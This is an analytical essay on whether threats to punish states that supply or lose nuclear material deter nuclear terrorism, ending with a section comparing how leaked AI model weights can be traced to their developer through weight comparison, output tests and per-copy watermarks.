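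The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, except when the Security Council authorises it or a state acts in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A terrorist nuclear explosion is large enough to be an armed attack, but it is difficult to determine whether the attack should be attributed to a state as well as to the terrorists.

In 1986 the ICJ ruled that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack by the supplier. The case concerned conventional weapons in a guerrilla war, and I doubt many governments would apply the ruling to the deliberate supply of a nuclear bomb. Practice has also changed since then. The Security Council recognised the right of self-defence the day after the September 11 attacks, and most governments accepted the American war in Afghanistan, whose rulers had sheltered al Qaeda and refused to hand over its leaders.

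A careless state that is now helping the investigation is in a very different position from Afghanistan's rulers. Force in self-defence has to be necessary to stop an attack or prevent the next one, and bombing a government that is already looking for the missing uranium does neither. International law forbids armed reprisals, which use force to punish a past wrong. States may penalise a wrongdoer in other ways, such as suspending a trade agreement, but these measures must not involve force.

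The argument for force is stronger if a second theft is under way and the government cannot or will not stop it. The United States and several other countries claim a right to act against terrorists on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. Many governments reject this claim. Even if it is correct, it would support a raid to recover the bomb, not a campaign against the state that lost it. Decker writes that states could legally impose penalties under the Charter's self-defence article when the Security Council fails to act. That seems too broad if the state was only careless, at least where the penalty is an attack.

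Using nuclear weapons would be even harder to defend. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the ICJ found that their use would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Losing one city would be a catastrophe for the United States but would not necessarily threaten its survival. The court also held that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. Corr's negligence doctrine would therefore probably be illegal as a threat, even if it were never carried out.

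A president might ignore international law after a nuclear attack destroyed a city, but the law would still affect whether allies offered bases, froze assets or supported a vote at the UN.

### A deliberate transfer by North Korea

If evidence showed that North Korea's leaders had sold terrorists a bomb, fault would be easy to establish. They would have deliberately broken Resolution 1540 and would score high on every part of Decker's scale. The practical problems are proving the sale, North Korea's ability to retaliate, and the possibility that it sold more than one bomb.

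Levi wants the United States to announce in advance that a president may retaliate on "compelling but imperfect evidence". Otherwise, North Korea might hope to escape retaliation by leaving a little doubt. He also wants the United States to agree with Japan and South Korea on procedures for deciding whether the bomb was North Korean, since they would suffer most from a North Korean counterattack and would be the most likely to ask Washington for restraint. Decker adds that American planners would need to consult China and rehearse the crisis beforehand.

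Sanctions would probably achieve little, because North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006. That leaves force, and Levi and Litwak disagree about how much to use. Litwak would warn North Korea explicitly that a transfer to terrorists could bring a non-nuclear attack that ends the regime. Levi would use substantial force against military targets but avoid nuclear weapons and leave the regime in power. A regime that expects to survive has reason not to fire at Seoul and to help find any other bombs it has sold.

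Litwak's threat would deter a sale better, but Levi's response would be safer to carry out. A president could make Litwak's threat and then respond as Levi proposes, but North Korea's leaders would have to believe before a sale that they would be overthrown for it, and afterwards that they would survive. I find Levi's response more convincing if another bomb may be missing. If investigators were confident that there was no other bomb, the case for restraint would rest mainly on the danger to South Korea and Japan, which is serious enough to justify it.

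Any attack on North Korea could also draw in China or Russia, a risk that was smaller when Levi and Litwak were writing. North Korea has had a defence treaty with China since 1961, and in 2024 it signed one with Russia that promises military help if either country comes under armed attack. China and Russia might refuse to help a government that had armed nuclear terrorists, but only if they believed the evidence.

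### A theft in Pakistan

Suppose instead that terrorists stole a Pakistani warhead with help from someone inside the army. Pakistan would say it had taken reasonable care, and would have some evidence. Litwak reports that 20,000 troops guard the nuclear sites, that staff are vetted on their politics, religion, finances and mental health, and that arming a warhead reportedly requires a 12-digit code.

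Critics would point out that Pakistan made theft easier by moving warheads by road and developing small battlefield weapons. American officials had raised these concerns with Pakistan in secret talks by 2015, so it could not claim it had no warning. A court would also ask whether the insider had used his official authority. If he signed the warhead out of its store, the removal might count as an act of the Pakistani state, even though its leaders were horrified.

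Pakistan's help would be valuable immediately. It could use its inventory system for warhead components to check within hours whether anything else was missing. It could also cancel or change codes and arrest the insider's contacts. Levi would rule out retribution in advance in most cases of lax security, partly to keep this kind of help.

Trying to seize the arsenal would be worse. After the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, Prime Minister Yusuf Raza Gilani warned that any attack on Pakistan's "strategic assets", meaning its nuclear weapons, would "find a matching response". American forces would have to find more than a hundred warheads, some on the move, and fight the troops guarding them. If they missed a few, Pakistan's army might disperse those in a hurry, which is when warheads are easiest to steal.

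Financial pressure is more realistic, because Pakistan depends heavily on foreign loans. Lenders could make new loans conditional on a joint inventory, fewer road movements and giving up the battlefield weapons. China, Pakistan's main strategic partner, could press for the same steps, and Litwak thinks China has its own interest in preventing nuclear terrorism in the region. But sanctions harsh enough to bring down the government could cause the breakdown of order that American officials fear. I expect the United States would demand control over the remaining weapons first and argue about compensation later.

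### A theft in Russia

A theft in Russia would raise similar questions of fault, but investigators would have more evidence because American specialists saw many of the sites' old weaknesses during the joint upgrades. In 2014 an advisory panel to the US Energy Department concluded that a sophisticated conspiracy could still exploit weaknesses at Russian sites. By early 2015 Russia had cancelled new upgrades at some of its closed nuclear cities. If the uranium came from one of these cities, an investigator could reasonably ask whether the cancelled work would have stopped the theft.

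Even with proof of a state's fault, the United States would have few ways to punish that state. Litwak holds that the United States would not plausibly retaliate against Russia with nuclear weapons, and that even a non-nuclear attack would risk nuclear war. Levi agrees that military retaliation is implausible and considers economic and political threats more credible but far weaker.

Economic penalties against Russia may be even weaker since 2022, when Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves over the invasion of Ukraine. That money would cover a substantial claim for damages, but Ukraine's supporters want it for Ukraine. Russia has also already lost much of the Western trade that new sanctions could have cut off. Washington could offer to lift some existing sanctions in return for records of the missing material and access to the site. This could be its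 only remaining leverage, though it would look like rewarding Russia for losing a bomb, and Ukraine might object strongly.

Russia would probably cooperate to some extent without pressure, because Chechen terrorists have probed its nuclear facilities and another missing bomb might be meant for Moscow. The most useful thing the United States could do in the first few days might then be to share what it knows about the device and ask Russia to check its stores.

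### How other nuclear powers might read the response

Even a limited American response could alarm governments that had nothing to do with the attack. Peter Hayes describes how this might happen in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018). Nuclear states use negative controls, such as locks and codes, to prevent anyone from firing their weapons without permission, and positive controls to make sure the weapons fire when the leader gives the order. A government can emphasise the negative controls in calm periods, but after a nuclear explosion it might relax them and prepare its forces for use.

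Other governments would see the preparations without knowing the reason for them. They might think the attacked state suspects them of sponsoring the terrorists, or is using the attack as an excuse to strike an old enemy. If they prepare their own forces, the attacked state may take this as confirmation of its suspicions. The danger can grow with each move, even if both sides are only trying to defend themselves.

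The countries under suspicion would depend on where the bomb exploded. After an attack in China, Hayes expects suspicion to fall on Russia, the United States or North Korea. After one in Japan, it could fall on China, Russia, North Korea or South Korea. Terrorists may also try to obscure who was responsible. During the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, the gunmen's controller tried to make sure that they all died, which would have made them harder to identify. A nuclear-armed group could go further and falsely name a state as its sponsor.

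Russia could mistake American missiles fired at North Korea for an attack on itself. Land-based missiles launched from the United States would pass over Russia, whose officers would have minutes to decide where they were going. The non-nuclear strikes on military targets that Levi prefers would reduce this risk, as would telling Moscow and Beijing about the plan beforehand. But a warning to Beijing could reach Pyongyang.

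Hayes thinks a terrorist attack could tip governments into nuclear war during an existing crisis, when their forces are already on alert, but he doesn't claim that it normally would. Analysts' estimates of the chance of an accidental nuclear war range from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, and he concedes that these have no objective basis. He allows that an attack might instead lead nuclear states to slow down and hunt for the terrorists together, though he considers this much less likely.

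The United States put its forces on high alert on 11 September 2001. When President Vladimir Putin called, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told him about the alert. By her account, he replied that he already knew and was standing down Russian exercises. But relations were much better then, and nobody suspected Russia of involvement, so the episode is weak evidence of how Russia would react if a terrorist bomb contained Russian uranium.

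Robert Ayson, a strategic scholar whom Hayes quotes, concludes that leaders should worry as much about how they themselves would respond as about the attack. This is a reason for the United States to choose a limited response in advance and to have a reliable way to explain it to Russia and China within hours. An early accusation adds to the risk, because a government that has publicly named a culprit may feel it has to act before the laboratories have finished their analysis.

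## Judging whether the warning has deterred anyone

By late 2026 the United States had been warning nuclear suppliers for twenty years. In that time no terrorist group had exploded a nuclear bomb or, as far as anyone has shown, received one from a government. This record is weak evidence that the warning deterred anyone, because it would also be quite likely if no supplier had ever taken the warning seriously.

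### Twenty years without an attack

The years without a nuclear terrorist attack are only weak evidence that the warning works, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year if the warning does nothing and 0.5 per cent if it works. The probability of twenty years without an attack is then 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, in the first case and 0.995²⁰, or 90 per cent, in the second. After those twenty years, an observer who started with even odds on whether the warning works should put the chance that it does at about 52.5 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take nearly 600 years without an attack.

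Allison (2018) uses similar reasoning in *Nuclear Terrorism* to defend a failed forecast. In 2004 he judged it more likely than not that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within a decade, and he bet colleagues $51 against their $49. He lost, but he compared the result to one toss of a slightly weighted coin, which provides very little evidence about the weighting. He then put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 per cent or higher, and no attack occurred in that period either.

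Two decades without an attack are still only weak evidence against Allison's forecast, though stronger than his comparison suggests. If his odds were right, the probability of two such decades was 0.49², or 24 per cent. If the chance of an attack was instead 5 per cent a decade, that probability was 90 per cent. Anyone who found the two forecasts equally plausible in 2004 should now favour the lower one by almost four to one. The record therefore suggests that nuclear terrorism is rare, but does not show why.

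The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack has other plausible explanations. Allison points out that no terrorist attack of any kind killed more than 100 people in the United States between September 2001 and the end of 2017. A threat against nuclear suppliers cannot explain that, because terrorists don't need foreign governments to supply rifles or trucks. He thinks most terrorists lacked the organisational skill for a very large attack, and that the campaign against al Qaeda's leaders and camps removed many who had it. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) rates the probability of nuclear terrorism as low, and credits both controls on nuclear material and the difficulty of building a device.

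Governments also held back long before Bush's 2006 warning. American intelligence agencies worried in the 1950s and 1960s that the Soviet Union or China might smuggle a nuclear bomb into the United States, but Litwak reports no sign in the available records that either country seriously considered it. Fear of retaliation may have restrained them, as it may have restrained Iran from arming Hezbollah with chemical weapons. If so, it did so without a special warning to suppliers, and Bush's warning may have added little.

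Better evidence would be a record of an official turning a buyer away because of the warning. No such record is public, and a regime that had considered selling would have little reason to publish one.

### Lieber and Press on anonymous attacks

Researchers can test whether a supplier could expect to stay hidden more easily than they can test whether the warning has deterred anyone. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) begin by arguing that giving terrorists a bomb makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to remain anonymous, because a leader who does not fear retaliation can attack directly.

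There have been no nuclear terrorist attacks to study, so researchers looked at how often investigators had identified the attackers in ordinary terrorist attacks. They used the Global Terrorism Database, which a research consortium at the University of Maryland maintains. The sample included more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013).

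| Attacks | Share traced to the attackers |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, 0–4 deaths | 40% |
| Worldwide, more than 100 deaths | 73% |
| In the United States or a major ally, 10 or more deaths | 97% (36 of 37) |

Lieber and Press attribute the pattern to governments putting more people and money into investigating deadlier attacks. A nuclear explosion would bring the largest investigation ever, and even hostile states might cooperate to clear themselves, as Iran and Pakistan did after September 2001.

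The next step is to trace the group to its sponsor. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* counts six states that sponsored terrorist groups, and most groups had only one or two sponsors. Of the six states, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A sponsor would also want a group it had trusted for years, which would narrow the search further. The paper calls it implausible that Pakistan would rely on Hezbollah, or Iran on the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba.

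A guilty government could still claim that thieves had taken the bomb. In an online discussion below Lieber and Press's *The Sham of All Fears*, Press imagines an adviser urging Iran's supreme leader to arm Hezbollah and then blame a rogue commander. He predicts that the leader would have the adviser hanged, because no sane ruler would stake his life on his enemies' mercy.

Lieber and Press's argument makes forensics much less important than American policy assumed. They expect investigators to rely mainly on intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies. Washington firmly blamed al Qaeda for the September 2001 attacks well before the group claimed them. Lieber and Press want officials to stop advertising gaps in nuclear forensics to potential enemies. If they are right, a government considering a deliberate transfer to terrorists already expects to be caught, and better laboratories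 would do little more to deter it.

### From the group to the supplier

The 97 per cent rate comes from only 37 attacks, so a true rate as low as about 86 per cent would also fit the data. Even at that rate, a supplier would have poor odds of escaping identification. The odds are better for attacks outside the United States and its allies, since more than a quarter of the deadliest attacks worldwide were not attributed to anyone.

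Conventional attacks may also be a poor guide to a nuclear one. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, agrees with Lieber and Press that a nuclear attack would probably be easier to trace, because ordinary weapons come from many places and nuclear material from few. But in Baxter's sample, governments identified the attackers much less often after chemical, biological and radiological attacks than after conventional ones. Groups also often claim responsibility for their attacks, but a group protecting a sponsor might not. A reader of the online summary asked how many identifications depended on such claims, and received no answer there.

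A larger gap is that the database records who carried out an attack, not who supplied the weapons. If investigators identify the group 97 per cent of the time and then find its supplier four times in five, the chance of finding the supplier is 0.97 × 0.8, or about 78 per cent. The four in five is hypothetical, because Lieber and Press have no comparable data on finding suppliers and rely instead on the short list of sponsors.

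That list did not include North Korea, the one country Bush had named. The United States removed North Korea from its official list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2008 and restored it in 2017. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, described the country as willing to "sell anything they have to anybody who has the cash to buy it". A government that sells for cash needs no long relationship with the buyer, so investigators would have fewer past links to trace. Leah adds that the supplier might be an individual such as Khan.

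Lieber and Press also leave out theft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepts their conclusion about deliberate transfer, but calls transfer a far-fetched route to a terrorist bomb and stolen material a more serious threat. After a theft, identifying the group would not reveal which state the material came from, so investigators would need laboratory analysis much more.

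Lieber and Press themselves depend on forensics when they argue that a guilty sponsor could not blame another country's stocks, because investigators would easily determine where the material came from. The long dispute over Libya's uranium suggests that tracing material can be difficult. Their case against relying on forensics is persuasive for a bomb that a sponsor gives to an old ally, but much less so for a cash sale or a theft.

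### North Korea's reactor in Syria

Bush's October 2006 warning covered transfers to states, and the closest thing to a test of it is the reactor that North Korea helped Syria build near al-Kibar, on the Euphrates. It closely resembled the plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007.

American intelligence officials described the project in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

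| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1997 | Nuclear cooperation probably begins |
| 2001 | Construction probably starts, after several visits by senior staff from Yongbyon |
| 2002 | North Korean officials buy equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria |
| 2006 | Cargo from North Korea probably reaches al-Kibar |
| 9 October 2006 | Bush issues his warning |
| Early 2007 | North Korean nuclear officials are in the area |
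| Spring 2007 | American intelligence obtains photographs from inside the building and concludes that it is a reactor |
| 6 September 2007 | Israel destroys the reactor before Syria has loaded any fuel |
| Soon afterwards | A senior North Korean delegation visits Syria, and advisers probably help assess the damage |
| Late 2007 | North Korean nuclear officials are in the area again |

Most of the help came before the warning, so the warning could not have prevented it. The officials gave no month for the 2006 cargo, which could have arrived before or after the warning. But some of the supplier's people were still near the site in early 2007, and a supplier that took the threat seriously would probably have brought them home.

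It is less clear when the help ended. The officials were convinced that it continued after the bombing. NK Econ Watch's *Syria-DPRK nuclear cooperation* (2008) quotes David Albright, an independent nuclear analyst, as seeing "little, if any, evidence" that it did. Both could be right if North Korea sent people to inspect the damage but supplied nothing new.

Albright also found it curious that Syria seemed to have no fuel for the reactor. Bush's warning clearly covered fuel, even if it did not cover the reactor itself. Nobody has shown whether North Korea held back the fuel because of the warning, whether it planned to deliver the fuel later, or whether Syria hid it.

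The American response was mild. According to Allison, the Bush administration urged Israel to take the matter to the United Nations and returned to the six-country talks with North Korea within weeks of the bombing. The administration did not publish the evidence until April 2008. A senior official said that announcing it earlier might have pushed Syria to retaliate against Israel. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) called North Korea's cooperation with Syria dangerous and named the six-country talks as one way to deal with it. Later that year the United States took North Korea off the terrorism list in return for inspections and first steps towards dismantling the Yongbyon reactor. North Korea expelled the inspectors about six months later.

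Allison concludes that North Korea went unpunished, and doubts that another such warning would be believable. The United States had reasons for restraint. Much of the help predated the warning, the buyer was a government, Israel had already removed the danger, and the talks offered some hope of limiting North Korea's own arsenal. But a future seller to another state could expect the United States to have similar reasons again. The case is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a supplier if terrorists used its material to destroy a city.

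North Korea could also take some reassurance from how long detection took. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) quotes the director of the CIA praising "outstanding intelligence work" on the reactor, but intelligence agencies identified it about ten years after the cooperation began, when it was nearly finished. They used photographs, satellite images and knowledge of who was visiting whom, which supports Lieber and Press's view that attribution depends mainly on ordinary intelligence.

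### What made nuclear material harder to steal

The effects of cooperative programmes are easier to check, because officials can count the weapons moved and the uranium shipped out. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left 22,000 short-range nuclear weapons across 14 of its 15 republics and 3,200 long-range ones in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go missing.

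Congress responded with Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme to help the former Soviet states secure or destroy weapons and material, and authorised $400 million for its first year. The short-range weapons went back to Russia, and the three other republics gave up the long-range ones. Allison reports that 25 years later nobody had found a loose warhead. This is also evidence from something not happening, but Russian and American officials could verify much of the work that led to this result, and most of that work came before Bush's warning.

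The number of countries with weapons-usable material has also fallen. Allison counts 52 in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. Litwak counts 32 in 2010 and 24 by the end of 2015, so they probably counted differently. On Allison's figures, fewer than one country a year gave up its material on average before 2009, and two a year did so afterwards. Litwak's figures also give a rate of more than one a year for the later period.

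The faster decline coincides with the four nuclear security summits that President Obama started in 2010. Leaders of about 50 countries attended and had to announce what they had done since the last meeting. Neither series has a figure for 2006, so the counts cannot rule out some effect from the warning. But most of the countries that gave up their material were not the ones Washington feared as suppliers. Pakistan and North Korea, which had more reason to feel threatened, kept producing material.

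Ukraine shows the benefit of removing nuclear material. In 2010 it had enough for about 15 bombs, some of it in Sevastopol, in Crimea. Allison attributes President Viktor Yanukovych's decision to give it up to "a combination of inducements and pressure", and all of it was gone by the 2012 summit. Two years later Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in eastern Ukraine. If the material had still been there, even better guards might have fled or changed sides.

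This progress has since stopped. The count had reached 22 by 2017 and was still 22 in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2023 index of nuclear security. The index also found that conditions were getting worse and that eight countries were adding to their stocks, including India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. The summits had ended in 2016, and most American work in Russia had ended earlier. The countries that still have material are also the hardest to persuade. The National Academies committee worried in 2024 that competition with other great powers was drawing attention away from terrorism, and recommended a review of agencies' budgets to make sure work against nuclear terrorism still got enough money.

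The record of thefts and losses is harder to interpret. The IAEA's database had grown to 4,390 incidents by the end of 2024, including 147 reported for that year. Most involve material that is useless for a nuclear bomb, and the total depends on how willing governments are to report. Bomb material still turns up occasionally. In January 2025 Takeshi Ebisawa, whom American prosecutors describe as a Japanese gang leader, pleaded guilty in New York to trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar. An American laboratory had found weapons-grade plutonium in his samples. Seizures like this show that some sellers are undeterred, but not how many others the warning has discouraged.

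### Iran's enriched uranium

A count of countries also doesn't show how much material each one has or whether anyone knows where it is. Iran counts as one country, but its most highly enriched uranium is now the largest known gap in the inspectors' records.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's rough measure of 25 kilograms each. Most bomb designs would need further enrichment, and thieves would also have to convert the uranium from a gas compound into metal.

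American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the IAEA had no information on Iran's stockpile and had told member states it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities".

The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was somewhat more reassuring in July. He told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that he believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). He said that satellites had shown no major movement and that some of the damaged sites were sealed off, but that only an inspection could confirm the uranium was there. Satellite images are good evidence that nobody has dug out a collapsed tunnel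 with heavy machinery, but much weaker evidence that nobody has taken away a few containers in a truck.

The agency did not make that assumption in its report of 1 September. It could not establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In November, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency did not know exactly where an underground enrichment site at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material.

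Nobody has publicly reported that any of this uranium has reached a terrorist group. But while inspectors are shut out, a theft or a secret transfer could go unnoticed for months, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the warning is working. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar whom Litwak quotes, thought Iran would continue to keep such weapons from its allies unless it faced an invasion aimed at overthrowing the regime.

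If terrorists used Iranian uranium, its unusual enrichment level and the inspectors' earlier records might help a laboratory recognise it. Proving Iran at fault would be harder, because Iran could say that American and Israeli bombs had wrecked the stores and scattered the guards. The United States would have to answer that claim before it could persuade others to hold Iran "fully accountable" for the loss.

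## Tracing leaked AI model weights to their developer

Someone who steals model weights copies a file and leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. Stolen uranium, by contrast, is missing from the store, even if inspectors can't get in to check. If a copy of the weights does turn up, investigators have to establish separately which model it is, whose copy it leaked from, and whether it caused a particular harm.

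A leaked AI model should be easier to identify than uranium, because the developer still has the original to compare with the suspected copy. Tracing where the copy has been is harder, because an exact copy has no wax, lead or dust on it to show its route. Linking the model to an attack is also harder, because an attacker can use it without leaving any of it at the scene.

### Comparing the weights directly

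If nobody has altered the leaked file, the developer can identify it by computing a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file, for the leaked copy and its own. Identical files have identical hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and people who obtain a model often modify it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material, or round its weights so that it runs on cheaper machines. Investigators therefore need a test that also works on modified versions.

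*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently. A language model has many layers, each with thousands of computing units, and the developer fills all of them with random numbers before training begins. If two developers start from different random numbers, the 500th unit in a layer of one model will resemble the 500th unit in the same layer of the other only by chance, even if both models learn from the same text. In a fine-tuned copy, that unit usually still resembles its counterpart in the original.

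The test works as follows:

1. Take the weights of the same layer from both models, with one row of numbers for each unit.
2. Measure how similar every row in one model is to every row in the other, then pair the rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*h*(*h*² − 1)). Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between the two members of a pair.
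4. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would produce a correlation at least this high.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

Suppose a tiny layer has five units, and the pairing matches the first three with their counterparts but swaps the last two. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and *r* is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, only five give a correlation of 0.9 or higher, so the p-value is about 4 per cent. In a real layer with 11,000 units, even a correlation of 0.1 would be much stronger evidence, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁵.

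Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models of the same design, which make 210 pairs. It recognised all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. The false alarm rate depends on the threshold investigators choose. If they call two models related only when the p-value is below 0.01, they will wrongly link about 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. The miss rate is less certain because, even with no misses in 69 pairs, it could be about 4 per cent, or somewhat more since many of the pairs share a model.

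The test also works after a great deal of further training. It identified Llemma as a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 was trained on. It also distinguished two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same text, starting from different random numbers.

This version requires both models to have the same design, and someone who deliberately disguises a copy can defeat it. A second version compares how the two models' units respond to text. It works on models with different designs, and it still recognised a model after the researchers had retrained one of its layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like those of a test that has one.

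A newer method, described in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), perfectly separated 21 related pairs of small language models from 24 unrelated pairs. These models had only about 30 million weights each, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models, though the method also correctly sorted ten public models with the Llama 2 design. The method's score shows only that two models are related by descent. A developer needs dated training records to show which came first, or whether both descend from a third model.

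Investigators also need known models to compare the suspect model with, just as they need known samples for uranium. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, have no documented parent. The tool of the same name takes a fingerprint of 100–300 megabytes from a model of about 15 gigabytes and checks it against a database of known models. It can return no answer, which reduces the risk of naming the closest match when the true source is missing from the database. But the models most worth stealing are secret, so their developers would have to run the comparison themselves or trust somebody else with a fingerprint.

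### Comparing only the answers

A thief may offer a stolen model as an online service without publishing the weights. Investigators can then only send it prompts and compare its outputs with the original model's.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the suspect model and the developer's model the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. The test also counts how often the suspect matches each of several unrelated models, called controls. If the suspect matched the developer's model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and no control on more than 480, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The test can still give a wrong result if the controls are poorly chosen, because unrelated models trained on similar text also give similar answers.

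Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90–95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. The share of correct flags could be much lower in a search where derivatives are rare. For example, a developer might check 1,000 online services, ten of which run a derivative of its model. A test that catches 85 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other services would flag eight or nine services that run a derivative and about ten that do not.

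*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that controls the rate of false accusations exactly. Developers usually shuffle their training examples at random, and a model memorizes the later ones slightly better. The test measures how well the suspect model predicts each example and checks whether this follows the developer's secret order, which an unrelated model could match only by chance.

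The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 in unmodified models, so the tests used queries totalling between 100,000 and 5 million tokens. Among 29 descendants of one model family, the three hardest to recognise had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who escaped detection this way would have damaged the stolen model. The method also revealed that a public model's documentation named the wrong version of its training data.

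Persuading outsiders of the weights' origin is difficult because they would need to see the order of the training data, which developers may want to keep secret for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 21 public models of one design | All 69 related pairs found |
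| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights | Small language models, 45 pairs | Perfect separation |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers, plus control models | More than 600 | 90–95% of flagged models were derivatives; 80–90% of derivatives found |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers, plus the training order | More than 40 fine-tuned models | p-value at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six |

A model's answers are generally weaker evidence than its weights because they vary more, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out. A service's hidden instructions and settings can also change the answers, according to *Stemma* (2026). But evidence from answers is improving. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested about 700 suspect models against five base models and outperformed several earlier methods. As in Kuditipudi's experiments, the few descendants it missed had usually lost quality.

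### Marking individual copies

None of these tests can distinguish a developer's own copy from the one it gave a customer if the two files are identical. The developer can tell them apart later only if it makes each copy slightly different before handing any out and records who received which.

One kind of mark shows up in a model's answers. *EmbTracker* (2026) describes a system for clients who train a language model together. Each client gets a copy that responds distinctively to its own set of trigger phrases. If a suspicious model appears, the developer tries every client's triggers to see which set gets the distinctive response. *CLMTracing* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that write code.

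A developer can also mark the weights themselves. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains how to rearrange or rescale parts of a model without affecting its answers, using a different pattern for each copy. If the pattern encodes a 32-digit binary number, about 4.3 billion different marks are possible. With 1,000 marked copies given out, an unmarked model has about a 1 in 4 million chance of matching one by accident. But further training can damage part of a mark, and accepting partial matches makes accidental matches more likely.

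Researchers disagree about how well marks last. *Watermarking across Modalities* reports experiments in which marks in the weights survived fine-tuning, rounding and the removal of some weights. But Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey that found no scheme that reliably survived both fine-tuning and the removal of weights. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model came from somewhere else.

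Even a perfect mark shows only whose copy leaked. The customer may have published the weights, or a thief may have taken them from the customer's computers. Matching plutonium to a reactor has the same limit, since it does not show whether the government sold the material or someone stole it. Marks are also less useful when weights are stolen from the developer itself, unless the developer keeps differently marked copies in different places.

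### Leaks since 2023

The two best-known leaks both seem to have started with people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA models and began giving the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files carried the model's name, so identifying it required no forensics. But if all the researchers had received identical files, nobody could tell from the weights whose copy had leaked. Meta has not publicly named the person responsible.

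In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu-70B to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model the French company Mistral offered only as an online service. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. He said the leaked copy was watermarked but didn't say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. Mistral could also have found the customer from its records or by asking.

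Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu-70B with Meta's Llama 2-70B and confirmed that one descended from the other. This fits Mensch's explanation that Mistral had built Miqu from Llama 2. Investigators with only Llama 2 on file would have been right that the two models were related, but would have wrongly traced the leaked model to Meta, which had published its own weights deliberately and had nothing to do with the leak.

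The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts of model weights. Neither leak contradicts that finding if theft means taking weights without ever having had permission to hold them. But the report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Those attackers would be the least likely to get caught, so the lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that there have been none.

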